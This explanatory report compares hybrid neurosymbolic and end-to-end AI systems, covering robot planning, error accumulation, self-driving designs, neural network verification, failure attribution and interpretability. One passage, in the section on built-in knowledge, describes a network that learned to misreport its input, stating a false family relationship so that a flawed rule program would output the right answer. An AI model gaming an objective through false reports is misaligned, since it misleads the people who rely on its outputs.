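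The hybrid learned from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, with no complete games. People labelled the moves in the demonstrations, and the data included which moves were possible from each arrangement of blocks, but nobody wrote the puzzle's rules. A solver derived a formal description of the task from this data. For each new game, the hybrid was given the starting arrangement and the goal, and a conventional planner found the sequence of moves. A separately trained detector located the blocks in camera images, and small neural networks controlled the arm.

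The end-to-end system was π0, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The team trained it further on 300 demonstrations. Half were complete three-block games, and the rest started from other valid arrangements. The model's only instruction was "Play Towers of Hanoi". In a second version, a planner supplied the correct moves one at a time as written commands.

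| | Hybrid | End-to-end π0 | π0 with correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block game | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

The hybrid used about 80 times less energy for training than the end-to-end version. The figures for π0 cover only the additional training, not the much larger original training, whose energy use is spread across many users.

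The baseline might have done better with more tuning. The team trained it for 30,000 steps with π0's default settings. One of these settings converts positions into relative movements, although the demonstrations already used relative movements. The team reports that turning it off did not change the overall pattern.

The puzzle also favours planning. It has a small number of possible arrangements, a few exact, fixed rules, and a goal that is easy to state, so a standard planner can solve it almost instantly. The blocks' different colours made them easy to tell apart, and nothing unexpected happened during a game. A robot tidying a kitchen would face objects without agreed categories and goals that are much harder to define. Marcus, who sees the study as support for neurosymbolic AI, acknowledges that this hybrid was purpose-built (Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic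 AI*).

Duggan and colleagues also asked general-purpose models to plan the moves from images. GPT-5 found the best plan in 84% of cases and gave an invalid one in the other 16%. Two small open models never produced a valid plan. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so this gap has probably narrowed.

### How errors add up

Suppose a system has five modules in a row, and each is right 95% of the time when its input is correct. If the errors are independent and nothing later corrects them, the whole system is right 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. If the modules all fail on the same difficult inputs, such as foggy images, the figure could be as high as 95%. If their failures never overlap, it falls to 75%.

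The same calculation applies to repeated steps, so it can help explain the Tufts results. A three-block game takes at least 7 moves, and a four-block game takes 15. If every move had the same independent chance of success as the single move in the test, the results would be:

| | Three blocks: predicted | Three blocks: measured | Four blocks: predicted | Four blocks: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
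| Hybrid | 93% | 95% | 86% | 78% |
| End-to-end π0 | 38% | 34% | 12% | 0% |
| π0 with correct plans | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

The three-block predictions are close to the measurements, which suggests that most of the difference came from how well each system carried out individual moves. This fits the team's observation that π0 failed mainly because it did not reach or grasp blocks accurately. The hybrid's arm controllers had an easier task because they received the positions of only the relevant objects, measured from the gripper. This advantage comes from dividing the work into modules rather than from symbolic planning.

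Planning mattered more with four blocks. Both versions of π0 appeared to repeat the three-block sequence, which starts by moving the top block to the wrong platform for four blocks. The version with correct plans appeared to do this even though it received the right command, so a correct plan helps little if the network doesn't follow it.

### Checks between modules

Checks can reduce the accumulation of errors. In the five-module example, suppose a check after each module catches 80% of its errors and never raises a false alarm. If the module tries again after each caught error and is right 95% of the time, its success rate rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 98.8%. The whole system is then right 94% of the time. But a network that reads the same image again will usually make the same mistake, so a retry helps most when it uses new information, such as another camera angle.

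If no retry is possible, the system can stop when a check fails. It is still right 77% of the time, but it stops in about 18% of cases and gives an undetected wrong answer in only 4%, so its failures are much easier to handle. This is probably the best argument that hybrid systems can fail more predictably, although the argument depends on how many errors the checks catch. Duggan and colleagues measured how often each robot failed, but they didn't test whether anyone could have predicted which games would go wrong.

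Later modules can also make up for earlier errors if they receive probabilities instead of firm decisions. A tracker, for example, might receive a 40% probability of a pedestrian in each of several video frames and conclude that someone is probably there. Training later modules on the real outputs of earlier ones also helps. It helped slightly in the knee X-ray study by Koh and colleagues.

It is hard to measure how much a symbolic check contributes to a large system. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system for engineering simulations, in which learned models propose actions and a rules engine can refuse them. On 100 new cases involving unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the whole workflow raised the share of airflow simulations that settled on a solution from under 1% to 74%. The team also tested the symbolic layer's own contribution, which was 13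 percentage points, but on a different measure concerning the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface.

Guarantees are also difficult to combine. A proof about a planner and a test of a detector do not automatically provide a guarantee for a robot that uses both. Marra and colleagues describe working out when guarantees for components extend to the complete system as a broader research challenge.

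### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the largest practical test of these designs. A traditional system uses separate modules to detect signals and road users, predict how the road users will move, plan a path and control the car. An end-to-end system uses one network trained to turn sensor data into driving commands. Many developers now combine the two.

Tesla's driver-assistance software is close to the end-to-end design. The company said version 12, released widely in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a neural network. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, argued that the interface between perception and planning is hard to define. One of his examples contrasted chickens about to cross the road with geese just standing there. A planner that receives only "bird" and a position cannot distinguish the two cases, much as the dashcam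 rule cannot respond to a fallen tree.

Waymo, which runs taxis without human drivers, described a mixed design in December 2025. Its modules pass learned internal values to one another, so training can send error signals back through the whole system. The system also produces explicit descriptions of objects and the road, which help a separate layer check the planned path. In January 2026, Nvidia described another mixed design, in which an end-to-end model runs alongside a conventional driving system. If an evaluator cannot determine with confidence that the model can drive safely, it switches control to the conventional system. This arrangement closely resembles the Simplex architecture.

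Waymo has published some of the most detailed safety data. In a 2025 study, its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and found that the driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Tesla has published the average distance between crashes for cars using its driver-assistance software, but a human driver supervises those cars and can prevent a crash the software would have caused.

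These figures can't show which architecture is safer. Waymo's cars use lidar (which measures distance with lasers), radar, cameras and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. The companies also operate on different roads and count crashes differently. Waymo's study compares its cars with human drivers, not with an end-to-end system using the same sensors. Waymo also changed its software during the study period, so the results don't describe a single design.

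A fair test would use the same cars, sensors, training data and routes, and change only the architecture. It would also need many millions of miles, because serious crashes are rare. Suppose one design has a serious crash every 5 million miles and the other every 10 million. After 50 million miles each, the expected totals are 10 and 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers can run both designs through many more miles in simulation, but the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches real roads.

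## Are the neural parts easier to analyse?

Dividing a system into modules makes some kinds of analysis much easier. Engineers can test a pedestrian detector on its own with labelled images and find, for example, that it misses people at night. An end-to-end driving network has no pedestrian output to test, so the same weakness appears only as an occasional bad decision.

Engineers can also test a module by replacing its output with correct answers. Suppose the dashcam system makes the wrong decision on 80 of 1,000 test images. With human labels in place of both network outputs, it gets only 10 wrong, and those errors must come from the rule, perhaps because it ignores fallen trees. If correct pedestrian labels alone cut the errors to 30, and correct red-light labels alone cut them to 65, the pedestrian detector is the better one to improve first. In a similar test in the Tufts robot study,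 π0 still failed when it received correct plans, so poor planning was not its main problem. These tests are informative only if each module does the job it is named for, and the low faithfulness scores of neural module networks show that some modules don't.

### Proving a property of a collision-avoidance network

Formal verification goes further than testing because it covers every input in a stated range. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It originally relied on a lookup table of over 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so developers tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 MB. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict"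 and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

Developers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but testing could not rule out a bad input between the ones tested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that can rule one out. An engineer states a property as a range for each input and a condition on the outputs, such as "if the other aircraft is close and directly ahead, 'clear of conflict' never has the lowest score". The solver then searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds one, the engineer has an example of the fault. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

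The network's 300 hidden units make the problem difficult. Each computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z), so it is either "on" and outputs z, or "off" and outputs 0. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which a standard method called simplex solves quickly, but there are 2³⁰⁰ such combinations.

Reluplex avoids most of them by starting with a guess and repairing it. Take a toy network with one input x, two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output y that adds them together. The claim is that y stays below 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. To look for an exception, the solver requires y to be at least 0.5:

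1. It sets every value to 0. This breaks the requirement, so it raises y to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two units, it raises the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That unit's input is still 0, and max(0, 0) is not 0.5, so it raises the input to 0.5, and x with it.
4. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, which correctly gives an output of 0.

Everything is now consistent, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample and the claim is false. The solver didn't have to consider the on and off cases separately here. It does that only for units it has already repaired several times. On ACAS Xu, splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

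Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two of them concerned another aircraft directly ahead, and the solver proved both for all 42 networks tested. A third property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow, failed on 35 of 36 networks. These failures were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Another exception was a real disagreement with the lookup table and required retraining. The slowest property took about 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and the solver timed out on four more.

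These proofs concern the advice and do not show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision. The solver also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so a rounding error could in principle invalidate a proof.

### How large a network can solvers check in 2026?

Verification has become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers produced in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108. The ACAS Xu problems, some of which once took days, now have a limit of 116 seconds each.

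The leading tools work mainly with bounds. Suppose the claim about the toy network is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. That bound is too loose to prove the claim, so the tool splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is positive, the second unit is off and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is off and y is again at most 1, so the claim holds. Graphics processors can work through many such cases in parallel.

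The networks in the competition vary greatly in size:

| Network | Weights | Typical property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | all paraphrases in a region get the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the advice is sensible for a range of encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | tiny changes to an image don't change its label |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | the same |
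| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | the same, for changes to between one pixel and all of them |

Solvers can therefore attempt networks with over 100 million weights, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to analyse. For example, a change to one pixel leaves most of a large network's units clearly on or clearly off. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder because their layers contain more complicated functions. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. AlphaProof's network, with 3 billion weights, is more than twenty times the size of the largest network in the table, and many language models are larger.

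The high success rate also depends on which problems people choose, since each has to fit within a time limit. One participant trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify, but the best tool still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 test problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. This kind of training can also reduce accuracy. One of the classifiers labelled 57% of its test images correctly, and the tool could prove that the label was both correct and stable under small changes for only 35% of the images.

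The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that other software can check, as Lean's users already do.

### Stating what a camera network should do

ACAS Xu was a convenient case because its inputs have names and units. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian, so the requirement "detect every pedestrian" can't be stated in this form. Most proofs about image networks instead start from one photograph and show that small changes to it don't affect the label. A network can pass this check for every photograph tested and still miss a pedestrian whose clothes look different from those in the photographs.

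Engineers can get around the problem by putting a second network in front of the one being tested. In two of the competition's benchmarks, this second network generates images from inputs that include an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. The solver treats the two networks as one large network, so engineers can state a property in terms of the aircraft's position. But the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and these may not include rain, glare or a dirty lens.

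Another option is to state the property in terms of learned concepts, such as "whenever there is a pedestrian, the car stops". Marconato and colleagues warn that a proof of such a property gives little assurance if the network has learned the wrong meaning for "pedestrian".

The solver can also check a neural module together with coded equations. In one benchmark, a network predicts how a power grid should run, and a second component calculates how far the prediction breaks physical limits, such as the maximum flow on a power line. The solver searches for any pattern of demand within a given range that would make the violation too large. This is useful for a hybrid system because it checks the interface as well as the network.

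### Why fixing one module may not help

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) examined a captioning system with three learned modules. A visual detector listed words for the objects and activities in an image. A language model generated 500 likely captions from those words without access to the image. A reranker then chose the caption that best matched the image.

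The team had crowd workers correct the output of each module, which simulated a better version without anyone having to build it. The workers added and removed words from the detector's list, deleted captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten. Other workers judged the final captions for 1,000 images:

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
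|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three modules | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Even a perfect reranker would have been limited, because for 19.2% of the images, most workers found none of the ten captions good.

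Correcting the activities seems to have made the captions slightly worse. The drop of 0.7 percentage points is only seven images and could be chance, but individual cases show how corrections can make a caption worse. The language model had learned which word sequences are common, and it sometimes couldn't make a sensible sentence from a correct but unusual list. One result was "A woman holding an office". Another image showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the computer from the list, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it gave a bear with glasses too low a probability.

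A later module can also come to rely on an earlier one's mistakes. Suppose a pedestrian detector's outputs are always 0.2 too high, and engineers have raised the braking threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 to compensate. A pedestrian who should score 0.6 scores 0.8, and the car stops. If someone later corrects the detector but leaves the threshold at 0.7, the same pedestrian scores 0.6 and the car does not stop.

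Testing modules separately would have missed these effects. The experiment was possible because people could read and edit what passed between the modules, and the full set of corrections cost only $1,850. So the modular design made the system easier to analyse, but the engineers had to run the whole system after each change.

### Finding the fault in a system of language models

Many current systems consist of several language-model components, such as a planner, a web searcher and a checker, that exchange messages in ordinary language. Anyone can read these messages, but finding the cause of a failure is still hard.

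Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three such systems. Experts marked the component and the step responsible for each failure. The team then tested whether language models could find them:

| Information available | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record, including each component's inputs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
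| Full record and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In all three rows, the models also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full record fell to 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step.

Newer models do better but are still unreliable. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on a different set of failures. The best score for finding the step responsible for the failure was 52.4% on short transcripts, which averaged 9 steps, and 39.3% on long ones, which averaged 29. Guessing at random would give roughly 11% and 3%. The latest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, were not tested and would probably score higher.

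The captioning system was easier to diagnose because it always ran the same three modules in the same order, and a correction to one module changed only the input to the next. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Broke the System?* that changing one step in a system of language models often changes the later prompts, the results from tools and the way the components coordinate. The rerun may then succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with the original mistake. This may be why being able to rerun the system added only three percentage points in the table.

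It is also less clear what counts as the cause. If a searcher invents a fact and a checker misses it, the checker is responsible under the rule that Chen and colleagues used, because the system could still have recovered until that point. Another team might reasonably blame the searcher. Even with an agreed rule, the experts' first independent labels matched only moderately well on the exact step.

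### What an interface leaves hidden

A module's name and output show what it is supposed to compute, but not how. This is a modest problem for a small detector, which engineers can test thoroughly, but a serious one for a language model. Using a language model as a planner doesn't simplify its billions of weights, although it may narrow the range of inputs that researchers have to consider.

One approach, rule extraction, summarises a network's behaviour in readable form. For example, engineers could run an ACAS Xu network on a million encounters and fit a decision tree to its advice. One branch might give "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is distant and moving away. A tree that matches the network in 97% of encounters is a good summary, but the other 3% may include the dangerous ones.

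Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the algorithm that the network itself uses. Two systems can give the same answers in different ways. To compute a² − b² for 5 and 3, one program might square both numbers and subtract, giving 25 − 9 = 16, while another might multiply their difference by their sum, giving 2 × 8 = 16. Rule extraction can't distinguish the two programs, because their answers always match. A mechanistic explanation has to establish whether the intermediate values are 25 and 9 or 2 and 8. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) calls agreement on the answers behavioural faithfulness and agreement on the internal steps explanatory faithfulness.

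Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal by changing the network's internal values. One well-known finding is the induction head, a mechanism that continues repeated text. If "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally" in a passage, the mechanism finds the first "Aunt" and copies the word that followed it.

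Such clear findings are rare because networks store more concepts than they have units, which researchers call superposition, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. To separate these, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal values as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often name these features, but the names are guesses that need testing, like concept names in a hybrid system.

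A model's internal values can reveal information that its answers don't. In the failure-finding study, Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these values, to recognise the faulty step. On short transcripts, a small Qwen model named the right step in only 11% to 14% of cases, while the probe found it in 48%. Part of this gap may exist because the probe, unlike the model, was trained on labelled failures. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The team therefore strengthened the link between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the fault and those that wrote the answer, and the model's accuracy rose to 30%.

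### Networks with a known algorithm

Interpretability methods are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the true algorithm inside a trained network. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2023, builds networks whose algorithms are known. It compiles programs written in a small language called RASP into transformer weights, without any training.

One example program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the input "x a c x", the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The network compiled from this program first marks each letter with 1 if it is an x and 0 if not. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, then averages the marks up to each position. Researchers can give an interpretability method only the network's weights and check whether it finds the marking and averaging steps. If it highlights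 other parts of the network, they know the method is wrong.

A method that works on a compiled network may fail on an ordinary one, because compiled networks are unnaturally tidy. Tracr gives each program variable its own separate place in the network's internal values, so there is no superposition to untangle. Lindner and colleagues also compressed some of their networks, which forced variables to share space. InterpBench, a 2024 successor, contains networks trained to follow a known algorithm instead of being compiled from one. Their weights look more like those of ordinary networks, but researchers still know which parts should do what. Both approaches mostly use short programs, so good results on these networks are only a first step towards understanding a large language model.

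### Symbols inside ordinary networks

Ordinary networks may contain more symbolic structure than is apparent from their weights. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), tests whether networks store structured information as tensor product representations, which pair each item, called a filler, with a role that gives its position. In "cats chase dogs", for example, "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object.

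A small example shows how numbers can encode these pairs. Let A, B and C be 1, 2 and 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying each letter by its role and adding the results turns CA into (3, 1) and AC into (1, 3). Simply adding the letters would give 4 in both cases and lose the order. In a real network, the items are also lists of numbers, and a further transformation mixes everything together. The general formula is

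E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the lists for each filler and its role, ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and W and b do the mixing. If the mixing replaces two numbers with their sum and difference, CA becomes (4, 2). Nobody would recognise C and A in that, but half of 4 + 2 is 3 and half of 4 − 2 is 1, so the information is all there.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal values of trained networks, then replaced the real values with those from the formula. If the rest of the network still gave the same output, the formula had captured the information that the output depended on. This worked for small networks that manipulated lists and for seven language models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. For GPT-OSS, they looked closely at arithmetic, logic, code and language.

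They could also edit the values. When the input was "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" so that it described the object instead of the subject. The model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula even worked for combinations that were missing from the fitting data, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. This is good evidence that the model stores words and roles systematically, because separate codes for each pair would not carry over to new pairs.

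If the result holds more widely, it could make language-model modules easier to analyse. Researchers would know what form to look for, and engineers might read a symbol straight from the model's internal values and compare it with what the model writes. The built-in calculator described earlier needs a similar method, since it has to find two numbers inside the model before adding them.

However, the formula describes only how a network stores a structure, so most of the computation that turns "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into an answer remains unexplained. The researchers also have to propose suitable roles, which is easier for a list or a short sentence than for a long conversation. And later layers may not always apply a rule correctly to a symbol stored inside the network, whereas a separate symbolic module would.

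## When does built-in knowledge help, and when does it hold a system back?

Built-in knowledge helps most when it is correct and training data are scarce. Knowledge that is slightly wrong can also help at first, but it limits how accurate the system can become. Statisticians explain this with two sources of error, bias and variance.

### Bias and variance

Suppose a route planner needs the average delay at two junctions, and engineers have timed n cars at each. Delays typically vary by about 2 minutes from car to car (a variance of 4). The engineers could average the n times for each junction separately, or they could build in the rule that both junctions have the same average delay and average all 2n times together.

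The expected squared error of an estimate is

bias² + variance.

Bias is how far an estimate is off on average, and variance is how much it would change with a different sample of cars. Separate averages have no bias and a variance of 4/n. The rule that the two delays are equal cuts the variance to 2/n, because each estimate uses twice as many cars. If the rule is true, the engineers need only half as many cars for the same accuracy. But if the true delays are 5.5 and 4.5 minutes, the shared average settles at 5 minutes, which is half a minute wrong for each junction. This adds 0.25 to the squared error however many cars the engineers time.

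| Cars per junction | No rule | Correct rule | Slightly wrong rule | Slightly wrong rule, applied softly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |

With fewer than eight cars per junction, even the wrong rule beats no rule. With more, it does harm.

The last column shows a compromise that moves each junction's own average only part of the way towards the shared one. The best fraction here is 8/(n + 8), which is 80% with two cars and less than 0.1% with 10,000. Calculating it requires knowing how wrong the rule is, so in practice engineers test several strengths on held-out data. Semantic loss and KBANN's starting weights are soft in a similar sense, because training can override them. A rule layer or a shield applies in full however much data arrives, which suits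 a safety requirement but not a rule of thumb. Marra and colleagues likewise treat the choice as deciding what to encode, how strongly to enforce it and under which assumptions.

Sometimes the training data cannot supply the missing knowledge. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) describes a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers, such as 1010 to 1010, from examples that are all even. The last digit is always 0 in training, so the network typically outputs 1110 when given 1111. More even numbers would not help, because the rules "copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" fit them equally well. A network built to use the same weights for every digit would copy the last one too.

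Convolution builds a similar assumption into image networks by applying the same filters across the whole image. The assumption is nearly right, and how much it helps depends on the amount of training data. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which assume much less about images. The transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million.

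A faulty rule can also damage the learned part of a hybrid. In one of the family-relationship problems that Stein and colleagues examined, the hand-written program could not deduce the answer from the correct facts. A prompted model extracted those facts, so it failed. The network trained through the program reported a false fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son, which led the program to the right answer. Training on final answers can teach a network to make up for gaps in the rules by misreporting the input.

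### What knowledge costs to write and maintain

The largest attempt to write down general knowledge by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984. His team entered everyday facts, such as "people stop buying things once they die", in a formal language. In 1986, Lenat estimated that the work would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017, Cyc contained about 24.5 million rules and other assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years.

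One reason for the growth is that everyday facts depend on context. "There are no vampires" and "Dracula is a vampire" are both reasonable entries, but they contradict each other. Cyc's developers therefore divided the knowledge into thousands of contexts, and whoever added a fact had to decide which contexts it held in. The developers also wrote many specialised reasoning programs, because a general one was too slow on such a large collection.

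Some organisations used Cyc for specialised tasks, but it never came to learn mainly by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would. Language models later learned much of the same everyday knowledge from text, though nobody can look up a single fact in their weights and correct it. Cyc is strong evidence against writing down common sense by hand, but much weaker evidence against building in small, stable bodies of knowledge. The equations for air movement in NeuralGCM, for example, fill a few pages and will still be true in fifty years.

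Writing a rule is only the first cost. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the later ones in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They estimated that a mature system may be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data between the learned parts and everything else. Three of the problems they describe matter particularly for hybrids:

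- **Entanglement.** If a network's inputs change, its use of all the other inputs can change too. Sculley and colleagues sum this up as "changing anything changes everything".
- **Hand-set thresholds.** Someone chooses a cut-off that suits the current network, and it becomes wrong after retraining, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian detector and the braking threshold.
- **Stacked corrections.** Suppose a detector misses cyclists at dusk, so an engineer adds a rule that lowers its threshold after sunset. Another engineer then adds a rule to deal with the false alarms. Improving the detector may now make the car worse, because both rules assume its old mistakes.

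Ordinary software avoids much of this with strict interfaces, which let a programmer rewrite one part without reading the rest. A learned module weakens that protection. The interface may still specify a number between 0 and 1 called "pedestrian", but retraining can change what 0.7 means.

Hand-coded rules are much easier to update than learned behavior. If a city bans turning right on a red light, an engineer can edit one line of code the same day and know that the change applies everywhere. An end-to-end network has to be retrained on new examples, and its developers then have to test whether it still turns right on red.

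### What AlphaGo's successors did without

The most direct way to test whether a piece of knowledge matters is to remove it. DeepMind did this several times with its Go programs, though it usually changed other things too.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version of AlphaGo. One network learned to imitate strong players from 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. A second network learned to predict the winner from a position. The program also played fast, rough games to the end, choosing moves with small hand-designed patterns of stones.

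A tree search used all of this to look ahead. At each position, it followed the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result so far after that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network gives the move and N is how often the search has already tried it. Suppose one move has Q = 0.50, P = 0.4 and N = 9, and another has Q = 0.48, P = 0.3 and N = 2. If the bonus is exactly P/(1 + N), the totals are 0.54 and 0.58, so the search tries the second move next. After thousands of these steps, the program played the move it had tried most often.

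AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the human games, hand-designed features and fast playouts that AlphaGo had used (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). It still had the rules, a network whose structure matched the board, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. It also kept a simpler form of search and used it to train the network. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so the network learned to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

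Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, with a network of the same design trained on human games. The human-trained network was stronger at first and always better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

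That score exaggerates the effect of removing human knowledge, because AlphaGo Zero also had a much better network. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features and playouts. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games:

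| Program | Knowledge that people supplied | Strength at Go |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, against Fan Hui | rules, human games, hand-designed features | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, against Lee Sedol | the same | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | the same | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | rules, board symmetries | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero | rules | beat a three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero | legal moves on each turn, results of games | slightly above AlphaZero |

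AlphaGo's rating rose by 1,119 points between the Lee Sedol match and Master, a version that still used human knowledge. It rose by another 327 points with AlphaGo Zero, which dropped that knowledge. So human knowledge probably held the program back, but better learning methods mattered more.

Search mattered most. When AlphaGo Zero played the move its network rated highest, without looking ahead, its Elo rating was 3,055. By the Elo formula, this version would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

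AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Rotating a chess position can change its value, so Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed the built-in symmetries, even for Go. They still supplied the rules, the grid and a few settings such as the typical number of legal moves. AlphaZero's 60–40 win over AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can win at Go without built-in knowledge of symmetry, although the opponent was an early version, not the one rated 5,185.

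AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs in the world. Chess programmers objected that the match settings put Stockfish at a disadvantage. In a 1,000-game match with different settings, published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

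MuZero then removed the rules from the search. In Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, three learned functions replace the simulator. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers. The second predicts the next list and any points scored from a list and a possible move. The third uses a list to estimate which moves are good and what the result is likely to be. The search runs on these lists instead of simulated board positions. MuZero still received the legal moves on its actual turn, and it practised in games that followed the real rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games.

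The rules of Go are exactly right, so giving them to AlphaZero did not hold it back in the long run. Removing them in MuZero mainly made the method usable where nobody can write the rules down, but it also made the system's planning harder to check. An engineer can print and check any position that AlphaZero considered, whereas MuZero's lists of numbers need not correspond to positions, because it was trained only to predict moves, values and points.

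A program can also learn to work without search by training on the results of another program's search. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network on 10 million chess games in which the search-based engine Stockfish had evaluated the positions and moves. The network reached grandmaster level in fast online games without looking ahead, though it remained weaker than Stockfish.

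### Stockfish kept its search

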